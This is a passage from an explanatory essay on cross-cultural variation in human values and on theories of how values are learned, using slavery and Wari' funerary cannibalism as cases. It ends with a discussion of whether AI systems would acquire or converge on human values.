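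If the share is 10 percent, then for two countries chosen at random, a person from the one with the higher average will typically outscore a person from the other only about 60 percent of the time. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of how much a person values independence. This counts against Benedict's view that each culture selects a different set of values and impresses it on nearly all its members.

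Still, the figure understates the differences between countries in some ways. People misread questions and tick boxes carelessly, and this random error adds to the variance within countries. In the example, if a third of that variance were error, the true between-country share would be 12 percent instead of 9. Broad questions also hide disagreement. Almost everyone can endorse "helpfulness", but countries differ much more when surveys ask whether divorce or homosexuality is ever justifiable.

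Small differences in values can also produce opposite practices. For example, support for a law might follow the same bell curve in two countries, except that the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above the point of indifference in the first and a quarter below it in the second. The difference between the countries would account for only about 6 percent of the total variation in support, yet 60 percent of people would favour the law in the first country and 40 percent in the second. If both decided by majority vote, only the first would pass the law. A visitor who judged the two peoples by their laws would greatly overestimate how much their values differ.

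### Whether values are growing apart

In *Everyday Norms Have Become More Permissive over Time and Vary Across Cultures* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms, such as how appropriate it is to laugh or argue in various settings. Societies that put more weight on care and liberty and less on purity had more permissive norms in general, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but they were stricter about behaviour that could bother others in a particular situation.

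When Eriksson and colleagues compared the answers with a similar survey from about twenty years earlier, they found that norms had become more permissive in most of the world, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Most of these norms concern manners, and people can change their minds about kissing in public without changing any of their values. But the common direction is interesting because Huemer claims that moral history has one too, and Eriksson and colleagues measured the change in norms instead of selecting examples.

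In *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether national values are becoming more alike. They used survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values had grown further apart. Values concerning tolerance and self-expression diverged most, mainly between rich Western countries and the rest. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, and neighbouring countries became more alike.

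Values can diverge even while every country moves in the same direction. If approval of divorce rises from 40 to 80 percent in one country and from 30 to 40 percent in another (again invented figures), both have become more tolerant, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 40. Huemer could therefore accept Jackson and Medvedev's result and say that some countries are ahead of others. But he would then be predicting that the rest will catch up, and forty years of data show little sign of that.

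The result also counts against Hopster's view that societies which trade and communicate adopt a common outlook. Trade and communication grew greatly between 1981 and 2022, but values converged only within regions. Perhaps people imitate neighbours and co-religionists more readily than distant strangers they see on a screen. The surveys did not ask about slavery, so they do not show whether agreement about it is weakening.

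### What living people can tell us about the past

The ethnographies that Curry and colleagues coded date from 1704 onward, but half appeared after 1967. By then almost every country had abolished slavery, and most of the societies in the sample had lived under colonial governments or missions. Some ethnographers recorded what old people remembered, as Conklin did among the Wari', but most described people who had grown up under laws unknown to their great-grandparents.

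A value found today among foragers, herders, farmers and city dwellers was probably common in the past, because people in earlier centuries lived in these ways too. Helping kin is clearly such a value. The argument fails for values that depend on something new. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, in every kind of economy, but a researcher who inferred that nearly everyone condemned it in Roman times would be badly wrong.

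Surveys repeated over decades show how far we can trust today's values as a guide to those of the past. If opinions about divorce can change a lot in forty years, we can't use today's opinions to estimate those of 1700. Preferences that hardly change while much else does, such as the high value people place on close relationships, are safer guides, but forty years is still a short time over which to test them.

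Researchers have to rely on texts for anything older. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* draws on inventories of acts that people in traditional societies expected the gods to punish. These lists are valuable because their compilers did not choose the items to fit a modern theory of morality. But, as with Hammurabi's laws, someone with the authority to write them down decided what to include.

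Even a survey taken at the time could not have settled what the slaves of Saint-Domingue thought of slavery, because their masters would have punished them for answering honestly.

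## How the same brain learns different values, theories of 2022 to 2025

Surveys and ethnographies record what people value, but not how they came to value it. Since 2022 several writers have tried to explain how people with the same kind of brain, such as the older and younger Wari', can learn opposite reactions to burial. Most work on artificial intelligence and hoped that studying how people acquire values would show how a machine might, while Rigoli and Lennon wanted to explain how cultures change.

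According to all of these theories, people are born finding some things good and others bad, and learn the rest of their values. The theories differ on how detailed the inborn part is, and on whether people learn mainly from reward, from language or from imitating others.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published shard theory in September 2022. It rests on three assumptions about the brain:

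- Genes do not specify most of its circuits in detail. The circuits start out more or less random, and the brain has to learn how to use them.
- The brain builds a model of the world by predicting what it will sense next and correcting its mistakes.
- Genes do build some simple reward circuits. When these respond to something, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts have just led to it.

CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward centre responds when a friend smiles. The brain works out which thoughts led to the reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in future. With enough repetition, this produces a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. When several shards are active at once, each favours the kind of plan that used to bring its reward, so a shard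 that formed around drinking juice favours plans that end with juice.

In this theory people have many values, which may not be consistent. A slaveholder could have learned to be tender in the nursery and indifferent in the fields, because different thoughts brought rewards in each place. He might never notice a conflict unless something activated both shards at once. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* may have done this for its readers by showing slaves as mothers about to lose their children.

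The assumption that most circuits start out random conflicts with Tooby and Cosmides's claim that people inherit elaborate mental mechanisms, such as one for jealousy. Pope and Turner argue that genes cannot refer to a concept that a person has yet to learn. Children learn about death at different ages, and the concept probably ends up in different brain cells in different people, so genes can't contain an instruction to connect those cells to fear. The same problem would apply to an inborn jealousy mechanism, which would have to recognise infidelity.

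The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that evolution never has to locate anything in the brain. It keeps whichever genes happen to build a working brain, just as it kept the genes that build a working spine. Pope and Turner answered that they agreed genes shape values and were asking how genes could do so, given this limit.

Their answer is fair, because a spine doesn't have to connect to something that each person learns in a different place in the brain. But genes may rely on simple signs that usually accompany a concept. Someone born with a disgust for the smell of rot will avoid most corpses without any concept of death. The Wari' mourners' nausea was probably this kind of reaction.

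*Shard Theory*, by the pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice (2024), compares shard theory with research on learning. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect a signal with a reward. But the theory does not deal with top-down influences, which may make learning less tied to particular contexts. This omission matters for the history of slavery, because the early Quaker dissenters opposed it by applying a general principle, pacifism, to a new case.

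### Inborn rewards and learned words

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain as part of his work on AI safety, agrees that people learn most of their desires from scratch. He thinks shard theory drew on an essay in which he argued this. But he pays more attention than Pope and Turner to the inborn reward circuits, which he considers intricate and they call crude. He estimates that describing these circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

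Byrnes says he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River in Massachusetts and a neighbour called Dani. Nobody has a gene for liking the Charles River, but genes that affect his sense of beauty probably contribute, and he would probably like it a little more if he had had his first kiss there. He adds that the inborn rewards change as the body develops, as sexual desire does at puberty, and that genes fix the large-scale wiring of the brain even if the details are learned.

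If Byrnes is right, the values people share depend heavily on what the inborn circuits reward, and much of that is still unknown. For example, he describes what inborn reward could make a person sympathetic to authoritarian politics as an open question. Explaining slavery would also require knowing whether people are born liking dominance, and how easily a stranger's suffering sets off their sympathy.

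In 2023 Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gave culture a much larger role. He proposed that most human values are concepts learned from language and only loosely tied to inborn drives. In his account, the brain learns a language by predicting it, and forms similar representations of words that people use in similar ways. A child who keeps hearing "brave" and "honest" in the same contexts as "good" will represent all three similarly. Praise and punishment attach pleasant or unpleasant feelings to a few basic words, and these feelings spread to words with similar representations. When an adult wonders what he should do, his brain supplies the answer that his culture has made most familiar.

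Millidge thinks culture has this much influence because inborn drives are weak most of the time. They strongly direct people who are hungry or in danger, but people who are fed and safe still have to decide what to do. He therefore expects cultural roles to lose their influence when they threaten basic needs. The siege of 594 BC only partly supports this. Starving people broke the rule against eating human flesh, but parents still could not eat their own children.

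The account also explains how people can acquire a value without hearing a reason for it. Someone who likes one idea and often sees it paired with another may come to like the second as well. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works and why unrelated political opinions often occur together. After the Somerset case, a reader proud of English liberty could have come to dislike slavery just from repeatedly seeing free England contrasted with slaveholding America. Millidge warned that his account was speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

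### Miller's objection and the study of twins

Miller mainly criticized shard theory for treating the mind as too close to a blank slate. If people learn nearly all their values from experience, he argued, genes should explain little about why people's values differ. Twin studies suggest that genes explain a good deal. A 2015 review by Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 human traits and found that genetic differences accounted for about 49 percent of the variation on average. Miller cited a heritability of about 40 percent for political values and reported that religiousness, moral intuitions and food preferences are also partly heritable.

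Gamma and Liebrenz, in *Rethinking heritability*, define heritability in this technical sense as the genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance in a population. They point out that the word also has a different and more common meaning in biology. To estimate it, researchers compare identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in one home. If *h²* is the share of variation due to genes and *c²* the share due to the home that twins have in common, their scores should correlate as follows:

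identical twins: r_MZ = h² + c²

fraternal twins: r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the effect of the home and leaves half of *h²*, so:

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

Suppose researchers ask twins how much they respect authority, and the answers correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins (the numbers are invented). Heritability is then h² = 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40. The twins' shared home accounts for 0.60 − h² = 0.20, and the remaining 0.40 comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error.

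The method assumes that parents, teachers and friends do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect the answers. If such treatment had added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation, the true heritability would be only 0.30. But people tend to marry those who share their politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike on political traits than the formula assumes. This makes the heritability estimate too low.

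Twin studies explain only the differences between people, so even a perfect heritability estimate would not measure how much of a value comes from the shared brain. Nearly everyone has ten fingers because of their genes, but when someone has fewer, the usual cause is an accident, so the number of fingers has a low heritability. In the same way, if every human inherited the same dislike of pain, its heritability would be zero.

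Heritability within a population also doesn't directly show why populations differ. Imagine three Britons in 1750 and three in 1850, again with invented numbers, whose approval of slavery depends only on an inherited respect for authority and on what everyone in the country is taught.

| Inherited respect for authority | Approval of slavery in 1750 | Approval of slavery in 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 3 |
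| Average | 7 | 2 |
| Low | 6 | 1 |

In each year, genes account for all the differences between the three people, so the heritability of approval is 100 percent. Yet teaching accounts for the whole five-point drop between the two years, because the genes are the same in both. In real history genes could also have changed, but four generations are far too few for them to have made much difference.

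For the same reason, culture may still have a large effect on people's values even though Miller reports that the family in which they grow up has little lasting effect on many of them. Twin researchers usually compare families within one society. In Britain in 1850, for example, almost every family would have taught its children that slavery was wrong. A twin study would not have detected the effect of that lesson, because a lesson that all children receive cannot explain why they differ from one another.

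### How learned values can be heritable

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts the twin evidence and says he firmly believes both that genes have a large influence on personality and that people learn their beliefs, goals and preferences within their own lifetimes. These views are compatible because people may inherit differences in what they find rewarding, and those who enjoy the same things will tend to arrive at similar lives and opinions.

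Byrnes illustrates this with a woman he calls Alice, who has an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas. She is not an authoritarian as a child, because her sheltered upbringing keeps her from meeting such ideas. By adulthood she has read more, lived in several places and come across them, and they appeal to her. This also answers one of Miller's arguments. Miller reports that the heritability of behaviour tends to rise with age. He would expect it to fall if genes only set up the reward system before birth and experience then took over. On Byrnes's account it should rise, because people need time to find what suits them.

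The influence of genes can be even less direct. A child with genes for a small body has more reason to fear fights and may learn to be cautious. Caution would then be partly heritable even if no gene affected the brain's response to danger.

Pope and Turner also denied that their theory rules out heritable values, and one of them guessed that genes explain about half of the variation. Miller's figures therefore neither refute shard theory nor support it, since it fits almost any degree of heritability. His stronger complaint is that the theory makes little use of what biologists know about what animals' preferences evolved to do. Without that knowledge, it cannot predict which rewards are inborn, and the rest of the theory depends on those rewards.

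### Rats, children and plastic discs

Rigoli and Lennon say more than the others about how a neutral thing becomes a value, and they draw on experiments. The process starts from innate incentives such as food and pain. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, adds that very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and cooperation with adults, and that children explore new things even when they get no other reward for it. He thinks people differ in how strongly they feel these incentives. Experience can greatly change their strength, as when a drug user develops tolerance, but is unlikely to remove them.

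One way to acquire an incentive is conditioned reinforcement, in which a neutral thing gains value by accompanying something that already has value. John Parkinson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. They repeatedly showed rats a visual signal just before giving them sugar water. Next they put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Finally they gave the rats a lever that produced the signal but no sugar water, and the rats pressed it again and again.

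The illness shows that the rats weren't pressing the lever to get sugar water. They no longer wanted the sugar water, so they must have wanted the signal itself. The experiment distinguishes wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means, which Herodotus's story about Darius and the funerals could not do. It also shows that an animal can acquire such a value without language, so Millidge's account can't cover every learned value. He allows for simpler learning from reward too.

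In an experiment published in 1980, Robert Rescorla trained animals to expect food after a visual signal, and then to expect that signal after a tone. After he made the food worthless to them, they stopped reacting to the visual signal but kept reacting to the tone. Rigoli suggests that the visual signal still served partly as a means to food, whereas the tone, one step further from the food, had become independent of it. Rescorla measured reactions rather than whether the animals would work to hear the tone, so this evidence is only suggestive. If people learn in the same way, a value several steps removed from its origin could long outlast the original reason for it, as honour seems to have done in the American South.

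Punishment works in a similar way. Rats avoid a lever that produces a signal they have learned to associate with electric shocks, and they prefer options that produce a signal that no shock will come. Obedience could gain value as this safety signal does, because to a slave or a serf it means that he will not be beaten today. But nobody has yet shown that the rats want the safety signal for its own sake.

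People may also learn by watching what happens to others, which Rigoli and Lennon call vicarious conditioned reinforcement. In a 1976 study by Sidney Arenson, some children performed a task and then saw a visual signal followed by a reward. Others only watched this happen to someone else, and a control group saw neither. Later, both the rewarded children and those who had watched were more willing than the control group to do something that produced only the signal. Rigoli and Lennon think stories can have the same effect. Historians have read French versions of Little Red Riding Hood as a sign of how much ordinary people valued shrewdness.

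Unlike Parkinson in his work with rats, Arenson did not make the reward worthless before the final test, so the children may have worked for the signal because they hoped the reward would follow. For this reason Rigoli wrote in 2026 that nobody had conclusively shown that people acquire values vicariously. He and Lennon had been less cautious a year earlier.

The remaining process is imitative incentive learning, in which someone sees what others want and comes to want it too. Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek studied it in 2008 with children aged three to five. The children received a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs did not improve their performance, so the children apparently did not care about the discs. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children had done to earn them. When they worked for discs again, they did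 better.

Rigoli regards this and similar studies as the best evidence for imitative incentive learning. The children had never seen anyone exchange a disc for something else, so he concludes that they wanted the discs for their own sake. But children who see others collecting discs might want them because they suspect the discs are useful, or because they don't want to be left out. Experimenters would have to rule out these motives to make the study as convincing as the one with rats.

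Other research on imitation has the same problem. In one experiment, people who read about someone trying to earn money tried harder to earn it themselves, but only if they already cared about money. The story seems to have reminded them of an existing value. In another, people made choices for a partner, and their own preferences then moved towards the partner's. However, the partner had told them after each choice whether it was right, so approval may have caused the change.

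### Serfs, plague and the speed of change

Rigoli and Lennon combine these processes into an account of whole societies. A society's laws, technology and economy determine what its members experience as they grow up. These experiences give them acquired incentives, which affect their decisions, and those decisions can change the society. One of their examples is Max Weber's theory of capitalism, in which religious values of thrift and hard work led Protestant merchants to help create a new economy, and their descendants, growing up in that economy, learned to want luxury goods and free trade.

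A French serf learned both from his lord's punishments and from watching other people. Researchers have found that people imitate those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and that children imitate those who seem to want to teach them. Medieval people believed that birth had placed them in separate orders, so Rigoli and Lennon think a serf would have imitated other serfs rather than nobles, who had high status but seemed too different from him. If so, serfs could live beside their lords for centuries and still hold different values.

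The Black Death strengthened the peasants' position, so one who refused the old terms might now receive better ones. In this framework, that success would lead him to value independence itself. Many of his neighbours would not yet have had such an experience, and people who imitate the majority would keep its old respect for obedience. Imitation should thus slow the change and leave people divided for a time between the old value and the new one.

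Rigoli and Lennon illustrate this point about imitation with English textile employers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, not with the plague. A few who profited from new machines may have come to value innovation, while most kept to the guilds' tradition and regulation because most other employers did. Rigoli and Lennon think slow change can be useful, since it keeps a group from discarding values that have worked and helps its members continue to cooperate. They also use imitation to explain why people keep up taboos and rituals that no longer bring any reward, especially when these are not much of a burden.

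The early history of the plague in England fits poorly with the idea that peasants had to learn to want independence. In 1349, about a year after the disease arrived, the king ordered labourers to accept the wages that were usual before the plague. He would have had no reason to do so unless many were already asking for more. Their asking so soon suggests that they had wanted better terms all along. New values could have contributed to the great English revolt of 1381, since many adults had grown up after the plague by then. But the rebels also had recent grievances, including a heavy tax.

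### Two children and a master

A standard formula describes how experience might produce such values. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972 as a model of conditioning:

V ← V + α(r − V)

*V* is the current value of something, *r* is how good or bad the experience that follows is, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each experience moves *V* part of the way towards *r*, and moves it further when the gap between them is larger.

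Suppose two enslaved girls have the same inborn rewards, so that a beating is worth −10 to each and warm praise is worth +5 (the numbers are invented). The learned value of defying the master, *V*, starts at 0 for both, and the learning rate, *α*, is 0.2. One girl's master beats her whenever she defies him. The other girl's master seldom notices, and her family praises her for it in secret. After one beating, the first girl's value for defiance is 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2. After a second, it is −2 + 0.2 × (−10 + 2) = −3.6.

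| Acts of defiance | Value of defiance to the girl who is beaten | Value of defiance to the girl who is praised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −3.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −6.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | −8.9 | 4.5 |

Years later each has a safe chance to escape, and each values life away from the plantation at 6. For the girl who was beaten, escape is worth 6 − 8.9 = −2.9, so she stays. For the other it is worth 6 + 4.5 = 10.5, so she goes. They have the same brain and the same wish to be free, but the girl who was beaten has learned to recoil from defiance, while the other has learned to take pride in it.

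The same formula illustrates Byrnes's point about heredity. If two children receive identical praise ten times, but one was born to feel it as 8 and the other as 4, their values for defiance will be about 7.1 and 3.6. A twin study would find that valuing defiance is partly heritable, even though neither child inherited the value itself.

The formula doesn't specify what the beaten girl will connect with the pain. She might come to dislike defiance, but she might equally come to hate the whip, the master or slavery. Or she may learn only that defiance is dangerous, a belief that would no longer deter her once the danger had gone. This seems to have been common. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union army when it came within reach. They would probably not have done so if years of punishment had taught them to value obedience.

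If the girl came to dread defiance and then moved to a place where it had no consequences, *r* would be 0, and five more acts of defiance would reduce her aversion from −8.9 to about −2.9. But because she avoids defiance, she may never have the experiences that would change her mind. Animals that have lost a learned reaction in one place often show it again in another, and Rigoli says nobody knows whether acquired incentives return in the same way. He also cites evidence that people form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them afterwards. The Wari' elders who still preferred the old funerals fit this pattern.

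### What the theories predict about slavery and cannibalism

None of the four theories was designed to explain slavery or cannibalism, so the predictions below are inferences from their main claims.

| Theory | Slavery | Cannibalism | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | A master is kind in some settings and cruel in others | At a funeral, disgust and duty compete | Whether people judge the same act differently when reminded of different settings |
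| Byrnes | In any society, people with certain inborn settings object sooner | Disgust at rotting flesh is common everywhere, but no gene forbids eating the dead | Whether twin studies in different societies find that similar settings predict who objects to cruelty |
| Millidge | Opinion changes when people begin to speak of slavery in different company | Children learn from talk which funerals are horrible | Whether the words near "slavery" in old newspapers changed before the petitions began |
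| Rigoli and Lennon | Values change after circumstances do, and imitation delays them | People who grew up with burial accept it, while their elders change slowly | Whether people who were children at the time of a change adopt new values sooner than adults |

Millidge's account may be the easiest to check, because historians have large digital collections of eighteenth-century print. A positive result would still leave the cause uncertain, since writers may have changed their words because they had already changed their minds. Researchers could test Rigoli and Lennon's prediction by interviewing people in a society that has recently given up a custom. They would need to separate the effects of age from those of schooling and religion.

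The theories mostly agree with one another and with the evidence on cannibalism. A shared inborn disgust explains why the Wari' gagged, and learning explains why they ate their dead anyway and why they hated burial. Their funerals were too unpleasant to be among the undemanding rituals that Rigoli and Lennon think imitation alone can preserve. The funerals probably also brought rewards, such as the gratitude of the dead person's family and relief from reminders of the death.

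Abolition is harder to explain, because the first Quaker dissenters had few people to imitate and often met with disapproval. They reasoned from principles they already held. Once the British campaign was under way, though, a person who signed a petition could expect approval from his neighbours and could see people he admired doing the same. Conditioned reinforcement and imitation would then both have spread the new value, which fits well with Christopher Brown's account of opposition to slavery as a sign of virtue.

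Rigoli doubts that being told something is a separate way of acquiring values. Someone who adopts a value after hearing it recommended may only want the speaker's approval, or may be copying what the speaker wants. This explains why a willing congregation adopts the values in a sermon better than it explains a lone dissenter. Millidge can explain the dissenter as someone who asked what he should do and found that his concepts of peace and slavery conflicted. That is the most promising of the four explanations, but it is among the least tested.

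Psychologists have also not shown how anyone comes to value something as abstract as freedom. The experiments used visual signals, tones and plastic discs. Rigoli suggests, in what he describes as speculation, that a person praised for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents may work out that all three are ways of respecting tradition, and then begin to value tradition itself. Millidge's account might help explain this, since a word such as "tradition" gives people a ready-made way to group these acts. An experiment could test whether children who know a word for such a group extend a learned value to new cases more readily than children who don't.

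## Whether the human case predicts the values of other learners, 2004 to 2026

Pope, Turner, Byrnes and Millidge studied how people acquire values because they wanted to know what a machine would come to value. An AI system that plans and acts on its own has to favour some outcomes over others, and many of the people who build such systems would like them to favour "human values". That is a single target only if people's values are the same, or would become the same after enough thought. Even then, a machine that learned from people might learn what they want without valuing it.

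### A plan that needed people to agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. He wants the diamond in box B but guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Handing him box A would respect his decision, yet in a sense he wanted box B all along. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Fred resembles the two mourners who would have exchanged funerals if they had exchanged beliefs, because correcting his belief would change his choice but not his values.

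Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should predict what everyone alive would choose if they knew more, thought faster, had become the people they hoped to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would predict what Fred would want once he had outgrown it. So besides correcting factual mistakes, the procedure allows a person's values to change, as long as the person would welcome the change.

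Yudkowsky cited slavery as one reason not to simply give the AI a list of good rules. A programmer in 1750 who built the morals of his society into a machine might have made slavery permanent. Yudkowsky expected that some practice we now consider normal will horrify our descendants as slavery horrifies us, and he wanted the AI to discover it early. He was also wary of letting present-day people veto the result, and pointed out that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

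The plan does not need people to agree about everything. Where the predictions varied widely, the AI would leave people's options open, and if they were too chaotic overall, it would stop and call a programmer. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. So widespread disagreement would make the plan useless but not necessarily dangerous.

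Yudkowsky was more worried that people might agree on something bad. He saw a real possibility that only a fifth of humanity would care about others after reflection, and that the rest would vote to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, or to rewrite the procedure so that it counted only themselves. He hoped that most people wish to be better, but this hope rested on an intuition he labelled "worthless reasoning". As a safeguard, he considered appointing someone who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off.

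The bad case depends on moral scope, meaning who is counted. Yudkowsky's procedure starts by counting everyone, which no slave society did. In Saint-Domingue, where slaves far outnumbered free people, the procedure would probably have ruled out slavery even if reflection had not changed any master's mind. In Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small minority, the result would have depended much more on what free people came to think.

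### Why people might not converge

Yudkowsky has also argued that value is "fragile", meaning that a very powerful AI with values only slightly different from ours could create a future with almost nothing we would care about. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why the same argument shouldn't apply to differences between one person's values and another's.

The argument depends on the difference between ordinary and extreme choices. Suppose Ann cares only about pleasure, while Ben thinks a life is only as good as its pleasure or its contact with real people, whichever is lower.

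| Option | Pleasure | Contact with real people | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening alone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A lifetime in a blissful simulation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Ann and Ben agree about how to spend an evening and could be friends for years without noticing that their values differ. But if Ann could rearrange the whole world, she would put everyone in the simulation, which Ben thinks is worthless.

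People already disagree in this way. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future is people living blissful lives without contact with reality, but Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse such lives. Carlsmith also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then separate. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all condemn stealing from the poor, but they would build very different worlds if they followed their principles to the end.

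Carlsmith accepts that people might come to agree after reflection, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". People also want some things for themselves or their families. Bob and Sally can each want good things for themselves without either being mistaken about anything.

Carlsmith does not accept that people should trust nobody else with great power, or even themselves after reading a book that changed them slightly, though the fragility argument implies this when followed to its end. He thinks a great many people would create a future far better than a worthless one. He suggests that if differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, some differences between people and machines may not be either.

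The evidence from human societies does not settle whether people's values would converge under ideal reflection. Curry and colleagues found approval of helping kin and returning favours, but these are everyday cases, where Carlsmith would expect agreement. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values had moved apart since 1981, but they measured what people thought after forty years of ordinary life, not after ideal reflection. The Quakers came closer to the sort of reflection Yudkowsky had in mind, because they argued about slavery for decades from shared principles. They came to agree in Pennsylvania, but in Barbados they silenced the dissenters. If even sincere reflection depends on what people stand to lose, an AI would have to choose which circumstances to imagine people reflecting in before it could predict the outcome.

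### Shared instincts as a target

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into drives we share with other mammals, human intelligence, and several thousand years of cultural history. They suggest that an AI should start with a rough model of the mammalian drives, such as attachment, fear and play, and learn the rest by observing people.

They hope that many conflicts between cultures will turn out to be about positions rather than values. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant can satisfy both. The method is similar to Duncker's. It works less well on slavery, because the master wanted another person's labour without consent and the slave wanted to be free.

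Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* offers an alternative to Yudkowsky's proposal. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can say whether Yudkowsky's process would converge, or on what. He would define human values as the evolved adaptations that affect which outcomes people prefer, and leave scientists and AI systems to identify them. He admits that evolutionary psychology is still too immature to supply the details.

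Dearnaley thinks these adaptations give only a "partial ordering", which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. They clearly rank human survival above extinction and fairness above unfairness. They do not determine how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion, so societies can settle that in different ways without violating human values. An AI would have to respect the existing rankings, but many different sets of goals would do that. His view therefore requires much less agreement than Yudkowsky's does.

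He still keeps a little of Yudkowsky's method. People evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce, and the same taste now makes many of them ill. In such cases he would have the AI predict what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, though perhaps without extrapolating very far.

A commenter objected that evolved human values also include ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, while concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. The history of slavery supports the objection. Dearnaley says our sense of fairness covers every member of the social group, and that in a world joined by trade the group is all of humanity. But the Atlantic trade joined African captives, Caribbean planters and English sugar buyers in one economy for centuries before most of the planters' countrymen thought the captives deserved equal treatment. Evolved fairness apparently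 doesn't determine who belongs to the group, and abolitionists mainly changed who people counted as members.

Dearnaley argues that people should give moral weight to beings that evolved but not to an AI that someone has built, because builders can make a machine that wants nothing for itself. He concedes that this feels exploitative. His argument resembles Aristotle's claim that some people are suited by nature to serve, but Aristotle was wrong about what slaves wanted, whereas Dearnaley is describing a machine that would refuse rights if offered them.

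Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise a deeper problem for any plan that relies on evolved values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone once gave you a pill that produces this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Some philosophers think evolution is like the pill, because it favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were correct. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial and do not claim that they succeed, but they think anyone choosing values for an AI has to consider them. They add that humanity's moral record makes human preferences a risky target.

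Dearnaley asks what people value and sets aside questions of moral truth, so the pill is not a direct problem for him. But someone who thinks slavery was wrong even when nearly every free person accepted it will want a definition of human values to do more than describe human instincts accurately.

### Whether a different mind would learn to be kind

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that a different kind of mind would probably not come to share the values that people would agree on. They make this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

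They begin with the wince people feel when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict other members of the group, and that each used his own brain as a model of the others' because their brains were so alike. This way of imagining other people was never completely separate from a person's own feelings, so imagining someone's pain hurt a little. Later, friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred into a general kindness.

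An AI starts without a humanlike brain to use as a model of people, so it has to learn about them as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why learning to predict people accurately should make it sympathize with them. They compare the AI to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood or skin. Even intelligent aliens might lack general kindness, for instance if they had evolved to help others in exact proportion to how closely they were related. They write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves, and they think an AI is even less likely to develop such concern by itself.

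They argue that human values also depend on accidents of history. Slavery ended partly because Christians believed that God had created all people equal. They would like to think that humanity would have rejected slavery without that belief, but they see little historical evidence for this. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and the differences would have accumulated. They therefore reject the idea that people could raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen.

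The historical part of this argument is weaker than the part about the brain. The early Quaker campaigners and many who followed them were Christians, but so were most of the planters. Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slavery on Christian grounds, and slavery long outlived him. Christian belief was clearly not enough by itself to end slavery, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue had reasons to want freedom that did not depend on it. A learner also does not have to repeat two centuries of campaigning to learn that slavery is wrong. Children today learn this from other people, and an AI can read what those people have written.

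Millidge draws a more hopeful conclusion from this. If people acquire their value concepts mainly by learning to predict language, a system that learns to predict the same language should form similar concepts. In 2023 he thought that language models, which learn by predicting large amounts of text, already had a detailed understanding of human values, and that this understanding would improve as the models grew. He also thought a machine could have an advantage over people, because it need not have the hunger and other drives that lead people to break their own rules.

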